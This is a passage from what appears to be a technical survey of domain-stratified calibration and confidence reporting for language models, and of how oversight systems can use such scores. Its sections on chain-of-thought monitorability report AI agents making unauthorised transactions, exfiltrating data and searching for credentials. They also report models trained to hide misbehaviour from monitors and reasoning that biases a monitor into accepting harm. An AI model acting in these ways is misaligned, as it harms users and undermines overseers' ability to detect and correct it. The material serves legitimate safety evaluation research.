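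Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict after the first test. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on. Cacioli used it to check whether models from the same developer are strong and weak in similar subjects. This seemed true of Anthropic's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini before correction, but only the result for Anthropic was significant afterward.

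Correction for multiple comparisons can be less conservative when the same questions appear in every domain. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compares 51 languages with English under a single confidence threshold. It resamples the shared questions for all the languages together, so the resulting band accounts for correlation between the comparisons. This works for translations but not for subjects, since a geography question has no equivalent in tax law.

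Shrinkage pulls each domain's score towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the score is less certain. In its simplest form,

$$\text{shrunken score} = w \cdot \text{domain score} + (1-w)\cdot \text{mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the true spread between domains and $\sigma$ is the domain's standard error. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.053, then $w$ is 0.47, and a measured score of 0.58 with a mean of 0.70 becomes 0.64. With only 5 errors in the domain, $w$ would be about 0.2.

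Shrinkage usually reduces the average error over many domains, but it does so partly by making unusual domains look ordinary. A domain with no signal and a measured score of exactly 0.50 would be reported as 0.61. More elaborate versions use what evaluators know about each domain. *Model-based metrics* (2021) uses a statistical model of the scores to borrow information from similar groups, which helps only if the model is roughly right. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) tested related methods on language models, in some cases with as few as 10 questions per subgroup. Scores predicted by a regression tended to be more accurate than directly measured ones in small subgroups, but not always in larger ones. A report that uses shrinkage should therefore publish the raw scores too.

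The strongest check on a suspicious domain is to test it again with new questions. The first score is biased downward because the evaluator chose the domain for its low score, but the score on new questions doesn't have this bias. If the domain's true score is 0.70, its first score might be 0.63, but the second will average 0.70. Splitting an existing test in half allows the same check, but with 10 errors in each half, the standard error rises to 0.075. Writing new questions only for the domain in doubt is more efficient. At 92% accuracy, 750 new questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.03, whereas adding 750 to each of the six domains would take 4,500.

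### What to put in a stratified report

The results described earlier suggest four breakdowns: by subject, language, kind of task and question format. The evidence is weakest for language.

Tests usually have too few questions to combine all four breakdowns. Six subjects, ten languages, three tasks and two formats make 360 combinations. A test of 10,000 questions would have about 28 for each combination, and a model with 92% accuracy would make about 2 errors in each. Separate tables for the four breakdowns need only 21 rows in total, with at least 1,000 questions per row if the test is evenly divided. These tables can miss a failure in a single combination, such as medical questions in Hindi. Publishing the individual answers lets other researchers look for such failures, and *meval* lets them set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine.

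Each row should give the score, its interval, and the number of questions, errors and missing responses. Missing responses matter because models may refuse more often in some domains. In an exploratory part of *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, questions that a model refused dropped out of the calibration comparison for that language. Each row should also give average confidence and accuracy, because ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

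This is how part of a report might look for the imaginary model from the geography and tax law example, for a tax adviser who expects 90% of questions to be about tax:

| Domain | Answers | Errors | Average confidence | Accuracy (95% interval) | AUROC | Share of expected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 500 | 25 | 80% | 95% (93–97%) | 0.5 | 10% |
| Tax law | 500 | 175 | 80% | 65% (61–69%) | 0.5 | 90% |
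| Whole test | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 80% (77–82%) | 0.5 | – |
| Reweighted to expected use | – | – | 80% | 68% (64–72%) | – | 100% |

The reweighted accuracy has a wider interval than the accuracy on the whole test because it depends almost entirely on half of the questions. If a test has only a few questions from a domain that users ask about often, reweighting magnifies the noise in that domain's score.

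Reweighting also assumes that the test questions resemble the users' questions within each domain, which a developer can't guarantee for every customer. Developers can publish each domain's scores separately and let each operator weight them by its own mix of questions. To recalculate ECE or a pooled AUROC, operators would also need the individual answers.

### What developers disclose about monitorability

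*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) proposes five indicators that developers should report, for example each quarter or with each new model. Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates after scoring each for qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders can verify it.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Breakdown requested |
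|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | – |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | By type of task |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation | By domain, and before and after the later stages of training |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Across standard scenarios, with shared types of threat |
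| Uplift | How much a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions | By threat scenario, plus an overall score |

The request for uplift is the best model for the other requests because it covers both the results for each scenario and the aggregate. Reporting both would expose a case where access to the reasoning improves detection in most scenarios but worsens it in one. One scenario must include biased reasoning, which could persuade a monitor to accept harmful behaviour.

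However, the proposal doesn't require developers to report the number of cases or uncertainty intervals. A developer could report that 0% of harmful actions in a scenario evaded the monitor after observing only five such actions. The detection indicator also omits false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect result. Reporting the true negative rate as well would fix this. Naturalness may not distinguish between models very well, since all five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum for legibility.

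Davies and Bearman specify what information developers should publish but mostly let them choose the tests, partly to make it harder to optimise for a particular one. They also expect several complementary indicators to expose a developer that improves one figure while neglecting the rest. But developers that choose their own tests can pick the domains in which their models look best, and their results are difficult to compare. Publishing the list of domains before testing would limit selective reporting without fixing the tests permanently.

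They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. A partial mark usually means that the developer covered one domain or method, published the result only in a research paper, or gave a summary instead of the data. Even for uplift, the developers used different tasks, conditions and measures, so their results are hard to compare.

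OpenAI's Astra card, one of the more detailed examples, breaks monitorability down by test environment, reasoning length and what the monitor could see. But the main charts show only environments where both Astra and its predecessor had reportable results at most levels of reasoning effort, so they can leave out an environment where either model rarely showed the behaviour.

OpenAI's minimum of three cases of the behaviour is also low. If the monitor catches two of the three, the Wilson interval for its true positive rate runs from 21% to 94%. In one environment, OpenAI plots results that fail its reliability check as hollow markers. This is better than leaving them out because readers can see where the evidence is missing.

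The same card breaks down misaligned actions in simulated office work. Astra's results are below, with and without a confirmation policy that tells it when to ask for the user's approval:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
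| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Unlike the overall rate, the breakdown shows that the policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions but not its data leaks. However, the table gives no counts or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the rise in service disruption from 0.0% to 0.3% reflects more than a single case. Even a rate of 0.0% is hard to interpret without a count, because a model that causes no disruption in 300 tasks could still have a real rate as high as about 1%.

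Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does give counts. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The overall rate of less severe flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials became more common, which the total alone would not show.

A breakdown can also confirm an average. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The difference was consistent across three sets of questions and eight kinds of instruction, so the overall result doesn't depend on one unusual domain.

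### The case for a single number

A single score makes models easier to compare. If one developer reports results for six subjects and another for nine different tasks, readers can't tell which model's confidence is more reliable. Giving both models the same test and comparing their overall scores would show this, at least for that test's mix of questions. Overall scores are also much more precise. In the atlas, they were reproducible, while the subject profiles were unreliable.

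Reporting one number also leaves fewer chances to pick a flattering result. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one in any of 20 domains. If the domains are independent, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement, and the developer could put that one in its announcement. Critics could likewise pick out a domain that seems to have got worse.

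Stratified reports are also hard for readers to compare. Lum and colleagues illustrate this with bar charts of three imaginary spam filters, broken down by the language of the text and the age of its author. Even with three models, it is hard to see which one treats the groups most equally, and a developer may be choosing among hundreds. They conclude that decision-makers need summary scores that account for sampling noise.

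These arguments support a headline score, but it doesn't have to be an average. A developer could report the mean of the worst fifth of domains alongside the overall score, fixing the domains in advance so that neither number depends on choosing them after seeing the results. In the example with six equal domains, the lowest score averages 0.63 and the mean of the lowest two averages 0.65, so averaging the lowest two reduces the bias only slightly.

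An operator deciding whether to automate tax questions still needs the row for tax law. How much the operator can conclude from that row depends on how many tax questions the model got wrong. With 175 errors, an AUROC near 0.5 is good evidence that the model's confidence will not identify its wrong answers. With five errors, the same score is mainly a reason to collect more tax questions before relying on the model's confidence.

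## Can recalibration or training remove weak domains?

Recalibration can close a gap between confidence and accuracy if the correction can vary by domain. It can't separate right answers from wrong ones where the model is equally confident in both. That requires new information, such as features of the model's reasoning or signals from its inner layers, or training that makes the model report something it previously left out. All of these methods have helped in experiments, but some changes that improved the average made results worse for particular languages or tasks.

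### What rescaling can change

A recalibration method changes the confidence attached to each answer but not the answer itself. It learns the correction from answers already marked right or wrong. The simplest methods use only the confidence score. Temperature scaling makes all scores more or less extreme by one common factor. Isotonic regression can apply any correction that never reverses the order of two scores.

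In the earlier example, a model reports 80% confidence on every question but is right 95% of the time in geography and 65% of the time in tax law. A correction that uses only the confidence score must map 80% to the same number in both subjects. Since 80% already matches the overall accuracy, neither method would change it.

Correcting each subject separately would set confidence at 95% for geography and 65% for tax. The ECE within each subject would fall to 0, and the Brier score would fall to the 0.1375 calculated earlier. The pooled AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.73, because tax answers now get lower scores than geography answers. With a 90% threshold, the system would accept all the geography answers and send all the tax answers to reviewers.

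But the AUROC within each subject is still 0.5, so the scores don't help reviewers find the 175 wrong tax answers. An increasing correction can't change this because it keeps the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression can lower AUROC slightly because it sometimes merges neighbouring scores into ties.

A reversed signal is easier to repair. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the 50 high-confidence answers included 16 errors and the 50 low-confidence answers included 4. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it would give both halves a score of 80%, and the AUROC would rise from 0.31 to 0.5. A method that replaces each score with the observed accuracy would give the high-confidence half 68% and the low-confidence half 92%, and the AUROC would rise to 0.69. An operator should first confirm the reversal on new questions.

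### Correcting regions that nobody has labelled

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested both confidence-only methods on the regions they found in 12 language models. Both methods improved calibration over all the data but worked less consistently in the miscalibrated regions. They also often made calibration worse where it had been good.

The alternative was to correct each score using the estimated miscalibration field $\hat\delta(x)$, the local gap between accuracy and confidence. Simply adding the gap could push a score below 0 or above 1, so they used

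$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) - f(x)\,\tanh\bigl(s\,|\hat\delta(x)|\bigr) & \text{if } \hat\delta(x) < 0 \\ f(x) + (1-f(x))\,\tanh\bigl(s\,|\hat\delta(x)|\bigr) & \text{if } \hat\delta(x) \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original confidence and $s$ is a single scale chosen on separate validation data. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the corrected score stays in that range.

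This correction reduced calibration error in both kinds of region without worsening calibration on the questions that were already well calibrated. The second result is partly built into the method, which barely changes a score where it estimates a small gap. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest for models whose field varied most.

Using one scale for both directions limits how accurate the adjusted scores can be. In the geography and tax law example, even a perfect estimate of the field could not produce both 95% and 65%. The value of $s$ with the lowest Brier score would give about 84% and 62%, because a score of 80% has much more room to fall than to rise.

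### Multicalibration

An operator who can name the important domains can ask for calibration in all of them at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with fairness in decisions such as lending. If a bank assigned every member of a poor community the same predicted chance of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average, its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would harm the members who were likely to repay.

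Their definition allows a tolerance $\alpha$. Within every chosen group, the people who receive a given score must have an average true probability within $\alpha$ of that score, though up to a share $\alpha$ of the group may be exempt. The groups must be identifiable from data available before the outcome. Calibration on every possible subset would require perfect predictions, because a subset could be chosen afterwards to include only the people for whom the outcome occurred.

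Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, set out a common version of the procedure:

1. For every group $g$ and confidence value $v$, find the accuracy $u$ of the answers in that group with that confidence.
2. Calculate the value of correcting each combination, which is its share of all answers multiplied by $(v-u)^2$.
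3. Take the combination with the highest value and replace its confidence $v$ with $u$.
4. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is below its limit.

In the example, geography and tax law each make up half of the answers, and each has a gap of 0.15. Correcting either one lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125, so either can go first. If geography goes first, its confidence rises from 80% to 95%, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to about 0.149. The next round lowers the confidence for tax law to 65%, and no gap remains.

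Overlapping groups require more rounds of correction. If the operator adds a group for questions in Spanish, correcting it may disturb the geography scores, so the procedure must check geography again. The procedure eventually ends, because every correction lowers the Brier score by exactly that correction's value, and the score can't fall below zero. As long as any group exceeds its limit, some correction of a meaningful size remains. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same holds for other standard measures of predictive loss, although the corrected predictor is more complex than the original. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) explains that the algorithms also keep rounding scores to a fixed set of values, since each correction applies to answers that share a score.

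The limit in step 4 is looser for smaller groups. Fedorova and colleagues allow an average squared gap of $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the data. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, a group with half of the answers may be off by about 4 percentage points, but a group with 2% may be off by 22. A small weak domain can therefore remain weak after the procedure, for the same reason that it may not show up in the measure MC.

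The procedure also needs many marked answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the number required. The bound grows only slowly with the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by nearly 3. The number needed in practice may be much lower.

### Using the reasoning to form groups

Multicalibration by subject can't separate right from wrong answers that share a subject and a confidence score. Multicalibration can separate them if the groups also depend on something about the individual answer. Fedorova and colleagues defined each group by a yes-or-no question about the answer's chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or independently checked a step. A language model answered these questions.

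One example comes from computer security, after confidence had been corrected by topic. Among answers with 70–80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so calibration looked nearly perfect. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of the answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. These percentages imply that the less accurate group contained 34 answers. Giving each group its own confidence would produce an AUROC of about 0.76 in this range, compared with 0.5 if all the answers shared one score. The typical gain is probably smaller, because this is one small example chosen to illustrate the problem.

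The main test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and four sets of questions. These are the Brier scores on questions the researchers had not used to fit the corrections:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
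| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% but left the average calibration error over topics and the error in the worst topic about the same. On three of the four sets, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topics alone. They also brought topic calibration closer to target than a single correction did, without using any topic labels. In the six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues show in detail, a single correction left high-confidence answers overconfident when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it didn't.

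However, the simplest step, a single correction for all answers, accounts for 65% to 86% of the drop in Brier score from the first row of the table to the last. Its effect is large because the original scores were very poor, but it can still leave individual topics miscalibrated.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can lower the Brier score only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss, and even then the score may not improve. The corrections also depend on how closely the marked answers resemble those the model gives in use. A predictor fitted to trivia may fail on politics, although the reasoning groups transferred fairly well between the four question sets.

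The approach can work even if the reasoning is unfaithful, as long as features of the reasoning still correlate with errors. The model gets no reward for the corrected score, so the method gives it no incentive to change what it writes. But the method has less to base its groups on if a model often writes little or no reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

### When ordinary calibration is enough

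Marked answers used for multicalibration can't also be used to train the original predictor. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) examined whether this trade-off is worthwhile, running 40,000 experiments on 8 datasets with 10 models. To make the comparison fair, when a model didn't use multicalibration, they trained it on the data that multicalibration would have used.

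On some tasks, training on all the data and then applying ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, calibrated predictions within groups better than setting data aside for multicalibration. Models that were well calibrated from the start also tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups. An operator should therefore try ordinary calibration first, then measure how well calibrated the model is in each domain.

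The result may not carry over to current language models, because the largest model in the study had 90 million parameters, about one-ninetieth the size of Qwen3-8B. The trade-off is also different for an operator who buys access to a finished model. A thousand marked answers from a company's own work can't improve the model's original training, so using them for recalibration takes little work beyond the marking.

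### Confidence outside English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, show how much calibration can vary between languages and why a single correction can fail. They tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU questions that people had translated into 14 other languages. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

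| Model | ECE in English | ECE in other languages | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
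| Olmo 3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All eight models discriminated less well outside English, and all but Olmo 3 were also less well calibrated. Because the questions were translations of one another, differences in subject can't explain the gap. On a second test with 122 language versions, Llama 3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.66).

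Llama 3's AUROC in Chinese was 0.51, so its confidence was essentially no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the model also got only 23% of the Chinese questions right, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so its problem in Chinese goes well beyond how it reports confidence.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for a better signal inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities for the next word. They applied the same final calculation to earlier layers and recorded the probability each gave to the answer the model eventually chose. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in somewhat earlier layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3. The researchers suspect that English-centred training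 shapes the last layer most strongly.

Their method, LACE, selects the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in each language and averages their probabilities. An operator can then add an ordinary correction for each language. The answers don't change. These are the results for two of the models on a separate set of questions, averaged over languages:

| Source of confidence | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
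|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 0.234 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 0.202 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.681 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| LACE, isotonic regression for each language | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.671 |

The temperature left AUROC unchanged for both models, as expected from the arithmetic. It improved Aya's calibration because Aya was overconfident in every language, so one correction could move all the scores in the right direction. Llama 3 was underconfident on average but showed some overconfidence in Chinese, and a single temperature can't fix both. Its ECE in Chinese was 0.42 and its accuracy was 23%, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.23 of the error, and the rest must be overconfidence.

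The earlier layers also contained information that rescaling could not add. Using them raised Llama 3's AUROC from 0.641 to 0.729 but barely changed Aya's. For both models, the version with the lowest ECE did not have the highest AUROC, so an operator who mainly needs to find errors might choose a different version from one who needs accurate percentages.

The size of Llama 3's calibration gain is uncertain. An average calibration gap of 0.224 should contribute at least 0.224² = 0.05 to the Brier score. Removing nearly all of that gap should lower the score by about as much, and better discrimination should lower it further, but the reported score fell by only 0.025, from 0.230 to 0.205. These results are hard to reconcile unless the Brier score is defined differently here. This discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROC gain.

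LACE can also worsen calibration in the model's strongest language. On mathematics problems that Llama 3 answered in its own words, it cut the average ECE outside English from 0.384 to 0.193 but raised the ECE in English from 0.148 to 0.181. The same happened on open factual questions. Since the method works separately in each language, an operator could keep using the last layer for English. To use LACE, an operator also needs a way to identify the language of each question, a small set of marked answers in each language, and access to the model's layers.

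### Does confidence training carry over?

A developer can train the model to state better confidence scores instead of correcting them afterwards. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They asked each model the same question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They used the accuracy of answers with similar consistency to convert this measure into a confidence score, then trained the model to state the score with its answer.

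The training data covered general academic questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). On new mathematics questions, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while its accuracy hardly changed. The model's stated confidence had been almost useless, but the variation in its answers already contained a signal, and training taught the model to report it. A model that shows no signal in one kind of self-assessment may therefore still have usable information.

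The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions that were not in the training data. They also tried adding a second task to the training, in which the model had to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Test | Measure | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
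| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law (LegalBench) | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Confidence training mostly carried over to new domains, but ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18, a change Steyvers and colleagues don't mark as statistically significant. The training could plausibly struggle with misconceptions, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood may repeat it consistently, and the training teaches models to express high confidence in consistent answers. The ECE doesn't confirm this explanation.

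The variety of the training data mattered. Models trained to compare questions from just one of the three datasets improved little or not at all on the other two, and sometimes got worse. Models trained to state their confidence as a percentage generally became no better at picking the easier of two questions, and vice versa. This fits the atlas result that the reliability of a model's confidence can depend on how the model is asked for it.

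Training on both stating confidence and comparing questions gave GPT-4.1 mini the best results in all three new domains, except for expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 70B benefited less broadly. Its discrimination improved when it stated confidence, but when it compared questions, its discrimination was slightly worse than that of a model trained only on comparisons.

### Training on the worst cases

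Developers can also make the worst results the target of training. The classic method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which researchers developed for image and text classifiers before the current generation of language models. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error. Group DRO minimises the loss in whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathrm{loss}_g(\theta)$$

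where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The method needs group labels for the training data, and it can misdirect effort if some groups are simply harder. Suppose the geography and tax law model could report only one confidence figure for both subjects. With the Brier score as the loss, ordinary training would choose 80%. Group DRO would choose 65%, because tax law has the higher loss at that figure. Tax law would then be perfectly calibrated, but geography would be 30 points underconfident, and the average Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.18.

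A model that can tell the subjects apart needn't make this sacrifice. But group DRO would still keep prioritizing tax law and leave geography's confidence uncorrected, because tax law has a Brier score of 0.23 even with perfect calibration, while geography's is only 0.07 when its confidence is 15 points too low.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, apply a similar idea to written reasoning. Their method needs no group labels, and no monitor takes part in the training. The model answers each prompt several times, and the reward for each attempt depends on how much its reasoning reveals about its output:

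$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ and $o_i$ are the reasoning and output of attempt $i$, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the output after a given chain of thought. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reasoning provides no information about the choice and the reward is 0.

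To focus on the worst cases, Anwar and colleagues use the lower-tail average (CVaR) described earlier, taken over the least informative 75% of attempts. The model therefore gains nothing extra by making the most informative quarter even more informative. They also limit how much the output can change after a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving its words private meanings.

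In the main test, they first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, its average monitorability score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on the 0–4 scale for legibility and coverage. Their method then recovered 56.3% of the loss in the average score, or about 0.18 points, and 60.8% of the loss in the worst-case score, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length.

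"Worst case" here means the least monitorable of four attempts at each question, averaged over all questions, not the worst subject. The training also compares attempts at the same prompt, so it isn't designed to give weak subjects extra weight. It could make the worst attempt at every question more monitorable and still leave one subject far behind the others.

Focusing on the tail did help somewhat. A version that rewarded the average scored lower on both the average and the worst-case measure in every comparison, although some differences were tiny. In other experiments, the method partly or largely restored monitorability in models that had learned to hide misbehaviour, and made unsafe responses easier to predict. The models often behaved better afterwards too. But the researchers had created the hidden misbehaviour deliberately, so it is unclear how well the method would work on problems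 that arise naturally in stronger models.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three open models to describe how a hint or other change to the prompt affected their answers. They tested each model on 12 tasks with three monitors. The average monitorability score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, but scores on some tasks fell substantially.

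Fu and colleagues also checked whether the gains depended on the lenient scoring of intervention tests. In the earlier example, a hint must have caused at least 75% of the hinted answers, and the monitor attributed 45% of them to it. The usual score of 0.6 is calculated as if the hint caused every flagged answer. If the monitor instead flagged all of the other 25%, it caught only 20 of the 75 percentage points, or 0.27. The true detection rate could be anywhere between 0.27 and 0.6.

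With the stricter bound, the average rose in 26 of the 27 combinations. But the two bounds sometimes give opposite results for a task. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one training method raised Qwen3.5-4B's lenient score by 12 points but lowered its strict score by 6. A developer who saw only the lenient score would count that task as a success.

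## How should an oversight system use self-assessments that are reliable only in some domains?

An oversight system can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept in domains where tests show that low confidence predicts errors. In other domains, it needs human review or an independent check. In the example below, reviewing every answer in one of these other domains catches more errors with fewer reviews than setting a stricter confidence threshold for all answers. In practice, it can be hard to tell which domain a question belongs to and to notice when the model's confidence becomes more or less reliable in a domain.

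### Five responses to one weak domain

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and the system sends those with low confidence to a reviewer. Domain A supplies 900 answers and domain B supplies 100:

| | Domain A | Domain B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Errors flagged by low confidence | 72 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 78 (65%) |
| Errors missed | 18 | 24 | 42 |
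| Correct answers flagged | 81 (10%) | 14 (20%) | 95 |
| Answers accepted | 747 | 80 | 827 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 2.4% | 30% | 5.1% |

Flagging low-confidence answers catches 65% of the errors overall. But domain B accounts for 24 of the 42 missed errors, although it is only a tenth of the traffic. In B, the system flags the same share of right and wrong answers, so the flags don't help identify errors there.

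The operator could respond in five ways. For now, assume that reviewers catch every error they see.

| Response | Answers reviewed | Errors missed | Missed errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 173 | 42 | 24 |
| One stricter threshold | 283 | 27 | 18 |
| A stricter threshold only in B | 213 | 30 | 12 |
| Full review of B | 253 | 18 | 0 |
| Independent check in B | 181 | 27 | 9 |
| Refusal to act in B | 153 | 18 | 0 |

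We assume that the stricter threshold for all answers flags 90% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers in A, and 40% of the errors and 40% of the correct answers in B. It requires 110 more reviews and catches 15 more errors. B's share of the missed errors rises from 57% to 67%, and 30% of the accepted answers in B are still wrong. The share of answers lost to a stricter threshold also varies by task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge? (2026)* raised the threshold for an AI judge from 0.7 to 0.95. When the judge verified answers, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 99.2%, but the system kept 28% of the answers. When it rated responses, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 69.3%, but the system kept under 2%.

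A separate threshold for B directs reviewers to the right domain but doesn't help them choose which answers to check. In the table, they review 60 of B's answers and find 18 of the 30 errors, as many as they would expect to find by picking 60 at random. Each review has a 30% chance of finding an error, however many they do. The operator should therefore review all of B's answers if catching an error is worth more than the effort of about 3.3 reviews, and none of them otherwise.

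An independent check doesn't rely on the model's report. It might rerun a calculation or compare the answer with a source document. The table uses a hypothetical check that, in B, replaces the model's confidence and flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. This check misses as many errors as the stricter threshold but requires 102 fewer reviews. Full review would catch the remaining nine errors with 72 more reviews, which is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than doing eight more reviews. A second language model may be a poor check, because different models often fail on the same questions.

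Refusing to act in B requires no reviewers there but loses 70 correct answers. It makes the most sense when mistakes are irreversible or reviewers are unreliable. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the answers they check, full review lets six of B's errors through, while refusal lets none through.

### When a higher threshold widens the gap between groups

In selective prediction, a higher confidence threshold usually lowers coverage, the share of answers the system accepts, and makes the accepted answers more accurate. But *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) showed that a higher threshold can improve accuracy much more for some groups than for others, and can reduce it for some.

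Researchers trained image and text classifiers on five datasets that contain misleading shortcuts, such as using a person's gender to predict hair colour. They grouped the examples in each dataset by correct label and shortcut, then accepted only predictions whose confidence exceeded a threshold. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group fell steadily on the hair-colour photos and fluctuated on three other datasets. On the fifth, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accepting only the most confident half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

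Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, $M$, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At threshold $\tau$, accuracy among accepted predictions is

$$\frac{\Pr(M \ge \tau)}{\Pr(M \ge \tau) + \Pr(M \le -\tau)}$$

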